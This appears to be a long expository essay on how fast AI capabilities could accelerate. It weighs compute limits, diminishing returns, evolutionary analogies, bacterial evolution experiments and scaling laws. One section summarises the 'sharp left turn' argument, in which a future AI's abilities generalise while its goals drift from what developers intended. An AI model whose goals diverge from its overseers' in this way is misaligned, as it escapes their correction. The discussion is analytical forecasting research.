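Some evidence suggests that extra thinking can replace part of the computation used for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 used its chip time more efficiently when it was allowed to reason for longer. They also built a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one and cost 53% more in total. However, the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means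 the result is consistent with no improvement in efficiency.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. They compared the predictions with a simple guess that the score would stay the same. The best models closed about half the gap between that guess's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation in training allows.

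Researchers can also test ideas on small models first. The computation for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the data, takes about a hundredth as much. In the earlier example, the company needed 100 full-size trials to find ten improvements. Testing all 100 ideas on small models would take about as much computation as one full-size trial. If twenty passed, including all ten that work, the company could test just those twenty at full size and find the same improvements with the computation of about 21 full-size trials.

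Testing ideas on small models first works only if the results predict what will happen in large ones. An idea that helps only at large scale would fail the first test, and the company would never find out that it worked.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation each trial needs. If training efficiency triples each year, as the retrospective on Cotra's forecast suggests, a test of a given size will need a third as much computation next year. But companies keep building larger models, and if their tests grow as fast as efficiency improves, they can't run more tests with the same computation.

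More chips don't remove the wait for results either, because a company can't use the result of one experiment to design another that is already running. *TasteVal* measures progress when experiments run one after another on a single chip, so its multiplier may differ from the one a large company would get.

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

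These results make it unlikely that a shortage of computation has already cancelled the benefits of AI assistance. They are less informative about what happens once agents do nearly all the work, when training could take up most of the remaining time. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR's analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless uses what he calls a naive extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* to suggest that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year.

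### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress depends on the average gain per trial as well as the number of trials, and Thorstad argues that this gain will fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and warier. He thinks the decline comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with AI systems would not remove it.

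Thorstad's main example is the computer chip. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research needed to keep up that pace grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Similarly, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not stop AI from improving somewhat. But he disputes that AI will quickly improve itself by many orders of magnitude, because even a small loss in productivity at each step becomes very large over many steps.

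Models of a software-driven intelligence explosion already include this effect. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips, and the better software then does more research. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined this possibility in 2025. The key parameter, usually written *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

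If *r* is 2, each doubling of software takes about 41% more research than the one before. But if AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient does it twice as fast, the next doubling takes 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, and so twice as long. The time per doubling changes by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2, so each doubling is quicker than the last whenever *r* is above 1. The table shows the months that each doubling would take if the first took six.

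| Doubling of software efficiency | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Total | 90 | 24 | 15 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so Thorstad's examples alone can't rule out an explosion. His chip figures imply a high value of *r*. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. If research had been growing at a similar rate beforehand, *r* was about 5. There was no explosion because people still did most of the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of researchers. A high value for chips also doesn't establish the value for AI software.

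A shortage of computation makes an explosion harder to sustain. The calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research. If limits on experiments mean that doubling efficiency makes research only 41% faster, *r* must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. AI systems with better research taste learn more from each experiment, so the shortage slows them less.

Thorstad's strongest reply is that *r* does not have to stay constant. A 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth slowed. Software progress could likewise accelerate for a while, then slow as software approaches the best performance that a given chip allows. An estimate of *r* from past research can suggest how a software explosion would begin, but not how far it would go.

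The forecasts are also sensitive to uncertain inputs. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research will speed up. This raised the probability of an explosion driven by better research taste alone from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as in their tests on one chip.

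### Cheap and expensive trials in other fields

Mathematics can move quickly because its trials need no experiments. An AI system can attempt a proof using computation alone, and a program such as Lean can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took less than five days, including the time its agents spent translating it into a formal language.

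The ease of running trials can't fully explain that speed, because mathematicians never needed a laboratory and had proof-checking programs long before 2026. Progress sped up because AI systems could make many more good attempts, and no slow step in mathematics delayed the results.

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language still take work to check. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

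Trials are much slower in medicine, since researchers must eventually give a drug to patients and wait. According to figures Thorstad cites, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. This decline continued even though computers became enormously more powerful over the same decades. However, the decline has causes besides slow trials, and the figures predate modern AI.

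Even a less dangerous product may need many people to test it. *TasteBench*, a competition in predicting the flavour of foods, draws on more than 21,000 human evaluations of 215 plant-based products, or about a hundred per product. Its organisers want a program that can predict a tasting panel's verdict, so that developers can reject poor recipes without waiting for a panel. Such a program could make most trials very fast, but training it requires people to taste the products.

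AI researchers can measure a code speedup within minutes, but they may need a run lasting weeks or months to test a new method for training the largest models. Most of the measured gains so far, including those in *TasteVal* and METR's randomised experiment, come from work with quick feedback.

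## Whether the rise of humans shows that progress can jump

Evolution can also illustrate sudden progress. Animals had nervous systems for over half a billion years without developing anything like human technology. The human lineage then reached the Moon within six or seven million years of splitting from the chimpanzee lineage. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* converts this to the timescale of AI research, though it acknowledges that the comparison is forced. If the field's seventy years correspond to the 500 million since the main groups of animals appeared, the step from chimpanzee to human would take about a year.

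### Yudkowsky's five premises

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used this history to argue that an AI able to improve itself could soon leave people far behind. His argument needs five premises:

1. Human brains differ little from those of other apes. They are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have a larger prefrontal cortex, but the main parts are the same.
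2. The gap in achievement is vast, and better brains account for much of it.
3. Further improvements to the brain did not become much harder for evolution to produce.
4. Steps that were fairly easy for evolution will not be especially hard for engineers.
5. An AI can use its gains to improve itself further, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

The first two premises suggest that modest changes to a mind can bring large gains. The others suggest that an AI could keep making such changes, at an increasing rate.

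Yudkowsky supports the third premise with fossil evidence that brain size in the human line grew at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step to modern humans took another 1.8 million.

He also uses the mathematics of selection. In a population of *N*, a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln *N*/*s* generations to do so. With half a million individuals, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. If later mutations had raised fitness by only a hundredth as much, each would have had a 0.06% chance and taken about 87,500 generations, or some two million years. Brains could hardly have changed as much as they did if mutations had spread so rarely and slowly. But this shows only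 that later mutations still helped their carriers to reproduce. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if everyone wants the cleverest available mate, being slightly more intelligent can greatly increase reproduction.

He defends the fourth premise by comparing what evolution and engineers can do. Engineers can plan a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has rarely produced because the intermediate forms are hard to reach. He also doubts that so short a period of evolution involved a great stroke of luck that an observation selection effect hides. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and argues that anyone who can make the cake should manage the icing. This assumes that engineers follow a route like evolution's. Language models could write essays before any robot could match a chimpanzee's skill with its hands, so it is hard to say how much of what chimpanzees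 can do developers have already reproduced.

Yudkowsky's second premise is the easiest to doubt. One can compare evolution with AI at three levels: Byrnes's outer algorithm (evolution, or developers with their training programs), his inner algorithm (a brain or a trained model), and effects, such as tools, cities or economic output. The premise uses effects to judge the inner algorithm, but the Moon landings also depended on a large population, writing and centuries of accumulated knowledge. The more of the gap these factors explain, the less of it is due to better brains.

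Yudkowsky considers the objection that sharing knowledge may have been a threshold that a species crosses only once, so AI could not repeat the gain. He accepts that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has crossed them all, or is already 99% of the way over any of them. People still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another or move a mind onto a larger machine. These are good reasons to think that large gains remain, but they don't show that the gains would come suddenly.

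Some of his evidence does concern brains directly. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work on less food. Human brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have brought enough benefit to justify the energy it used. This supports the claim that better brains mattered, but not that they mattered more than culture.

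### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky with an argument about the outer algorithm. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that takeoff will probably be continuous, because someone usually builds a slightly worse version of an invention first. Humans look like a counterexample, since no slightly less capable species built slightly worse rockets before them.

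Christiano replies that evolution was selecting chimpanzees mainly for success at a chimpanzee's way of life, which makes little use of the abilities that later gave humans such an advantage, namely technology, science and the ability to pass on culture. He expects steady change in whatever a process selects for, but other features can change very quickly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that steadily improves its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions.

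Developers, by contrast, always select AI systems for usefulness. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, someone will probably make it early on. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise continuously, without much unused potential building up that a later change could release. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky partly accepted the reply, agreeing that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, which evolution never did. But he argued that brains selected for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He saw no reason to assume that AI would pass through a stage with most of a human's abilities but a tenth of the impact. The Astral Codex Ten essay sides with Christiano on this point, concluding that the example of humans deserves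 little weight.

Christiano's reply is weakest where developers can't select for usefulness directly. Developers trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it also gained the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, which no one had selected for. A company will notice and improve such an ability once it appears, but may not predict it beforehand.

### Whether developers could overlook something as important as culture

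In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He put the chance of a "yes" at roughly 50% for the first question and 30% for the second. Christiano's reply seems to hold only if both answers are yes, because he treats human culture as something evolution neglected and assumes that AI developers will not neglect anything comparable.

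On the first question, Ngo thinks chimpanzees have good memories and social skills but lack language and other means of passing on what they know. He gives a 40% chance that this is mainly because culture has little value until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten generations on average, counting the inventor's. At 95% it lasts twenty, and at 99% a hundred. A steady improvement in copying can therefore cause an abrupt rise in the value of culture, even if selection never changes direction. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. An animal that copies slightly better might learn to catch fish but not to build houses, so the number of skills it can pass on could still grow gradually.

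Ngo gives 45% to an explanation closer to Christiano's, that culture would have been useful but selection for it was weak. Evolution acts mainly on individuals, and an animal gains nothing from language if no others speak it. Listeners also need some protection from liars. Ngo points out that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that people could breed chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture requires complex mental abilities that are hard to evolve.

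On the second question, Ngo thinks developers could make oversights like evolution's. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for a long time after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. While researchers overlook an idea, computers keep improving, so the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to training and don't understand the result well. They may have to train models on whatever they can measure and hope for more general abilities, which would make their position more like evolution's.

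A commenter calculated that, if the two answers are independent, Ngo's numbers imply a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that both are "yes", and so an 85% chance that Christiano's reply fails. The commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after several layers of argument and counter-argument, he was less confident that they were still discussing the right thing.

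Another commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood Christiano, whose point was about what evolution selects for, not how well it does so. Someone who has studied physics for years may learn abstract algebra very quickly when they need it, but their algebra improves abruptly only because they weren't trying to learn it before. Ngo then imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. The commenter expected this to go much more smoothly than human evolution did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run that experiment, but AI benchmark scores are a rough substitute because developers do select for them.

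### How culture makes small differences large

The people who made stone tools 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as the people who made nuclear weapons, so most of the change in between must have come from knowledge that people passed on.

A simple calculation shows how that knowledge could take off. Suppose each generation keeps a share *p* of its parents' knowledge, makes discoveries that add a share *b*, and also discovers one unit of knowledge from scratch. The stock of knowledge *K* then follows

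*K*<sub>next</sub> = (*p* + *b*) × *K* + 1.

Knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − *p* − *b*) if *p* + *b* is less than 1, and grows without limit if it is more than 1. The table shows two groups that start with no knowledge and have the same talent for discovery, with *b* at 5%.

| Generations | Knowledge if each generation keeps 94% | Knowledge if each generation keeps 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 64 |
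| 200 | 87 | 632 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 million |

After fifty generations, or more than a thousand years, the groups don't look very different. After a thousand generations, one group has about 21,000 times as much knowledge as the other. A slight change in the inner algorithm can therefore have enormous effects without any change in how evolution works. Knowledge grows smoothly throughout, but someone who measured only brains would not have predicted that growth.

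Yudkowsky describes a similar threshold in the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in 1942. Each time the physicists withdrew a control rod a little further, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Once each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, the number doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that culture can advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches later generations. At two adjustments a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. The ten-thousandth is an assumption, as is treating one adjustment in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of selection. But culture would still be faster unless the estimate were about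 100,000 times too high.

The cultural account is weaker at explaining when the jump happened and why it happened only once. General reasoning and culture seem to have appeared together in humans, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. There may also have been several jumps. Progress accelerated again after people began farming, and Yudkowsky asks why, if sharing knowledge was a single threshold, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech.

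### The sharp left turn and Pope's reply

In 2022 Soares used the same history to warn of a "sharp left turn", in an argument that *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes. Soares guesses that some AI will eventually generalise far beyond its training and master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting for rocket engineers. He also guesses that its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intended, will not generalise as its abilities do, much as humans kept the desires that had once led to more children but then invented contraception.

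Yudkowsky explains the difference by arguing that mistaken beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, while nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

The sharp left turn argument is based on an analogy between the human brain and a future AI, both inner algorithms that learn much faster than the processes that produced them. The analogy draws on only one species, and it doesn't identify the change that would make an AI start to generalise widely.

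Pope argues that the human jump happened because culture began to preserve a small part of what each generation learned, which made progress vastly faster. In most species, each generation takes billions of learning steps, then dies and passes on only its genes, with slight changes. Brains had been improving smoothly before the jump, but this mattered little while nearly everything they learned was lost.

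AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. Gradient descent stores what a model learns in its parameters, which developers keep. They also put most of their computation into one large training run, whereas a process like evolution would divide it among millions of small models and delete each one. Some researchers have tried nested training, in which an outer process improves the way an inner one learns. In one such method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, compared with billions of times as much in evolution. Later work achieved similar results with almost none of that inner computation.

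Developers often train new models from scratch, which looks like the same kind of waste. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so reusing the earlier work would save little. For example, if each model uses ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or a ninth, of what the latest one uses.

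Pope concludes that forecasters should leave evolution out of the argument. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they seek out new data to train on. But he expects either to cause a smaller relative jump than culture did, and thinks people could study both in advance by experimenting on current systems.

### What Pope's explanation leaves out

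Pope's argument about the relationship between the outer and inner algorithms depends on his being right about why humans pulled ahead. One critic doubts that he is, because other animals also pass on some of what they learn, for example when the young imitate their parents. In certain areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond similarly when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so. If animals could already copy one another, it is surprising that evolution left such a large benefit unused. The critic suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and lead to discoveries such as fire and trade. A reader defended Pope by pointing out that these older channels carry far less information than speech, and that imitation shows how to do something without explaining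 why it works.

Byrnes raises a more serious problem, because it would remain even if Pope were right about early humans. He argues that open-ended progress has three parts, and that Pope explains only the first: producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Language models absorb human culture during training, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave people, but they might be unable to extend that culture indefinitely by themselves.

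In Byrnes's example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. They can judge whether an idea makes sense, their judgment improves with practice, and they discard beliefs that turn out to be wrong. In January 2025 he wrote that public AI models did not combine these three abilities to any significant degree. An AI that gained the missing abilities could go far beyond existing human knowledge. The efficiency of AI training would not prevent such a jump in the inner algorithm's abilities.

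AI systems have since gained some of these abilities. In the Navier–Stokes proof that Lo and Zhao describe, OpenAI's agents shared partial findings and built on the promising ones. Later models can also train on published results, so AI systems, like people, use writing to pass on some of what they learn.

But most of what a model works out in use is still lost, because its parameters don't change. It normally can't access work from an earlier conversation unless someone has saved it in a file or a memory system. This resembles the waste that Pope describes in evolution, and by his reasoning, progress should speed up if developers find a way to preserve more of this work. The size of the gain depends on how much of the lost work is new and useful. The gain may also arrive gradually, as Christiano would expect, because saved notes and archives of programs already preserve some of the work.

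Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, asks why the two routes that Pope considers possible would not also speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Another critic sees both routes as close parallels to culture, because an AI that improves the training of its successors is doing much the same as people who work out how to teach others. Pope answers that neither route would suddenly start a process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

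So far the evidence fits Pope's expectation. AI already contributes to AI research, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate is far below Pope's factor of 100,000 for culture. But METR measured a period when people still did much of the research. Also, in the example of the two groups, even the one whose knowledge would eventually grow without limit had less than twice as much knowledge as the other after fifty generations.

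## Dead ends, chance and what can be forecast

Nobody can rerun human evolution to test how predictable it was, but biologists can repeat evolution in bacteria. Richard Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* are the best-known test of whether a search that relies on blind variation makes predictable progress.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the bacteria into fresh liquid, where they multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can make descendants compete with their ancestors or restart evolution from an earlier point.

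Fitness here means how fast a population grows compared with a competitor in the same flask. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues found that average fitness over 50,000 generations follows a power law, a curve in which one quantity depends on a fixed power of another. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formula for fitness after *t* generations as

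*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)<sup>0.095</sup>,

where the ancestor's fitness is 1. This gives 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000 and 1.81 after 100,000. Improvement keeps slowing down but never reaches a ceiling. When Wiser's team fitted the curve to the first 20,000 generations alone, it predicted the later ones accurately. A rival formula with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

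Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data from more than 1,100 competitions. The power law predicted a gain of 3.9% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the rival formula predicted 1.3%. The bacteria gained 5.1%, so the power law was much closer, though still somewhat low.

Chance played a large part in producing the smooth curve. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose in steps during the first 2,000 generations or so, when single mutations had large effects. Later mutations brought smaller gains because the bacteria were already fitter, and lineages with different good mutations competed with one another. A simple model with just these two features produces a power law. Nobody could have predicted which mutation would come next, but the total gain depended on so many mutations that the order hardly affected it.

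The 2015 test covered only nine of the twelve populations, because the standard competition no longer worked for the other three. One of those three had evolved to use a different food.

### The population that came to use citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability, although each had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every common single-letter change to its DNA to occur many times. Shortly after generation 33,000, one flask turned unusually cloudy because its population had grown several times larger. Frozen samples showed that bacteria able to use citrate weakly had existed by generation 31,500.

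Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski asked whether this required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had first made it possible. They restarted the population from samples frozen at different times, as described in their 2008 paper, which is reprinted in Blount's *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011). If a single rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to evolve the ability again.

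| Replay | Successes from samples before generation 20,000 | Successes from generation 20,000 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| In flasks, for about 3,700 generations | 0 of 12 | 4 of 60 |
| On plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 0 of 40 | 5 of 300 |
| On similar plates, for 45 days | 0 of 800 | 8 of 2,000 |

All 17 successes came from generation 20,000 or later. The largest experiment is weak evidence by itself, because even if the 800 early cultures had succeeded at the same rate as the later ones, they would have produced only about three successes. Together, though, the three experiments strongly favour the explanation that earlier mutations made success more likely.

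Even prepared bacteria rarely succeeded. The 60 later flasks produced four successes in about 220,000 combined generations, or one per 55,000. At that rate a single prepared population would take 23 years on average to succeed, and the time until one rare event typically varies by as much as its average. This is the same problem as Arthur's five-wheel lock. Growth measurements would also have shown no partial progress on citrate. Erik Quandt and colleagues later identified one of the preparatory mutations and found that it improved growth on another substance, acetate.

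Leon, D'Alton and colleagues note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that after thirty years only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use citrate. Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde dispute how much this reveals about evolution in general. Working with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants within 12 to 100 generations by leaving the bacteria without other food for much longer. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde agree that no further cases have appeared in Lenski's experiment, but they argue that this makes the ability seem harder to evolve than it is.

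Lenski disputes their interpretation, but both sets of results can be right. In his flasks, bacteria have less than a day to benefit from citrate before the next transfer. The ability appears reliably when selection for it is strong and lasts long enough, so its unpredictability in Lenski's experiment depended on the conditions there.

### A formula for a language model's errors

AI developers have a power law of their own. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

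*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *E* is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because the next word can't always be predicted. The other terms measure the error added by the model being too small and by training it on too little text. Researchers call formulas like this scaling laws.

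They find the constants by training many small models and fitting the formula to the results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to the Chinchilla paper's own results for a large collection of web text and found *E* = 1.87, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488 and *α* = *β* = 0.353. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives

*L* = 1.87 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 2.57.

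At this loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%. The table shows what the formula predicts for larger models, using the standard estimate of computation, 6 × *N* × *D*.

| Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.57 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.18 | 11% |
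| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.01 | 13% |

Returns diminish here too. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, and therefore about 50 times as much computation.

The formula is more reliable for choosing a model's size than for predicting its loss far in advance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computation grew. Still, like the average fitness of Lenski's bacteria, the loss is the total effect of a great many small improvements, and developers can predict it much better than most things about a new model.

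### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

People care less about a model's loss than about what it can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, which small models lacked and larger ones had. They defined an ability as emergent if nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models, a definition quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). Such abilities would resemble citrate use, appearing unpredictably while the average improves predictably.

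Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how models are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that a score counting only perfect answers can jump while the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a single mistake ruins the answer, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

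| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00001% |
| 40% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |

If we count only perfect answers, the first two models look useless and then performance rises rapidly, but someone who scored each step would see steady progress and could have predicted the rise.

The jump is still real for a user, since a program with one fatal mistake doesn't run. But part of the surprise is avoidable if someone thinks of the right finer measure before the ability appears.

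Later work suggests that better scoring removes only some of the surprise. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some sharp jumps remain even with smooth measures. In one study of 34 models, all those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, at a similar point in training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. On other tasks, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance falls as models get larger, or falls at first and then recovers. Performance is more predictable in controlled conditions, where *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation.

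A more promising method is to predict the loss first and then the ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But a model may perform no better than chance on a hard task until its loss falls below some threshold. Developers can forecast when a model will reach a given loss, but they can't easily find the threshold until some model has crossed it. They also keep changing the training data, so the same loss no longer corresponds to the same abilities.

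Chance also affects the results of training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small networks to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in their training examples. The networks differed in their seed, which randomly set their starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks doing well and others badly. By choosing particular seeds, the researchers could make performance rise smoothly with network size or jump suddenly.

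Suppose a network of one size has a 20% chance of ending up in the good group, and a network twice as large has a 40% chance. Average performance across many networks rises smoothly with size, but a developer who trains only one network of each size may see a jump from failure to complete success, or no change.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used averaging to predict improvement on a puzzle where networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Averaging more than 100 training runs for each point made it possible to fit a curve that correctly predicted the later improvement. Blount's team similarly needed thousands of replays to measure how likely citrate use was to evolve. Companies can repeat training runs this way with small networks, but a company that uses most of its computation on one large run sees only one outcome.

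### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test recently rose very fast. The test puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

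Such a rise doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. If a model starts with a 1% success rate and its odds of success double every month, it reaches 72% after eight months. It would still be below 8% after three months, and most of the increase would come in the second half of the period. The two endpoints fit both this path and a single leap.

The scores available in March gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from, because a model that is about to improve and one that is stuck can both score close to zero. Earlier results on similar tests were more informative. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. A forecaster who knew how quickly models had improved on that test could reasonably have expected a model to solve the new one within a year or two, without knowing which model would do it or how.

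### When a rising score leads to a dead end

A score can also rise steadily and then stop for good. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, which had a limited time to move. Their program randomly changed the networks and bred from the best, using two different definitions of "best".

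Under the first scoring method, a robot scored well if it finished close to the maze's exit. Under the second, called novelty search, it scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished, regardless of its distance from the exit. In the harder maze, several corridors led close to the exit but were blocked by a wall. To get out, a robot first had to move away from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times, with up to 250,000 robots per run. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 runs, choosing parents at random solved it in 4, and rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 3.

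The blocked corridor is a dead end because every small change to a robot stopped behind the wall takes it further from the exit. Novelty search escapes because it stops rewarding robots for reaching a place once enough others have been there. Robots then have to go somewhere new to score well, and in an enclosed maze the exit is eventually one of the new places.

When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could find endless new places by wandering off, and neither method solved the maze in more than 5 of 100 runs. Novelty is a useful guide only if there are few enough ways to be different, or if something else restricts the search to interesting ones. The space of possible AI designs has no such boundary, which may be why systems such as FunSearch preserve variety but still select for a score.

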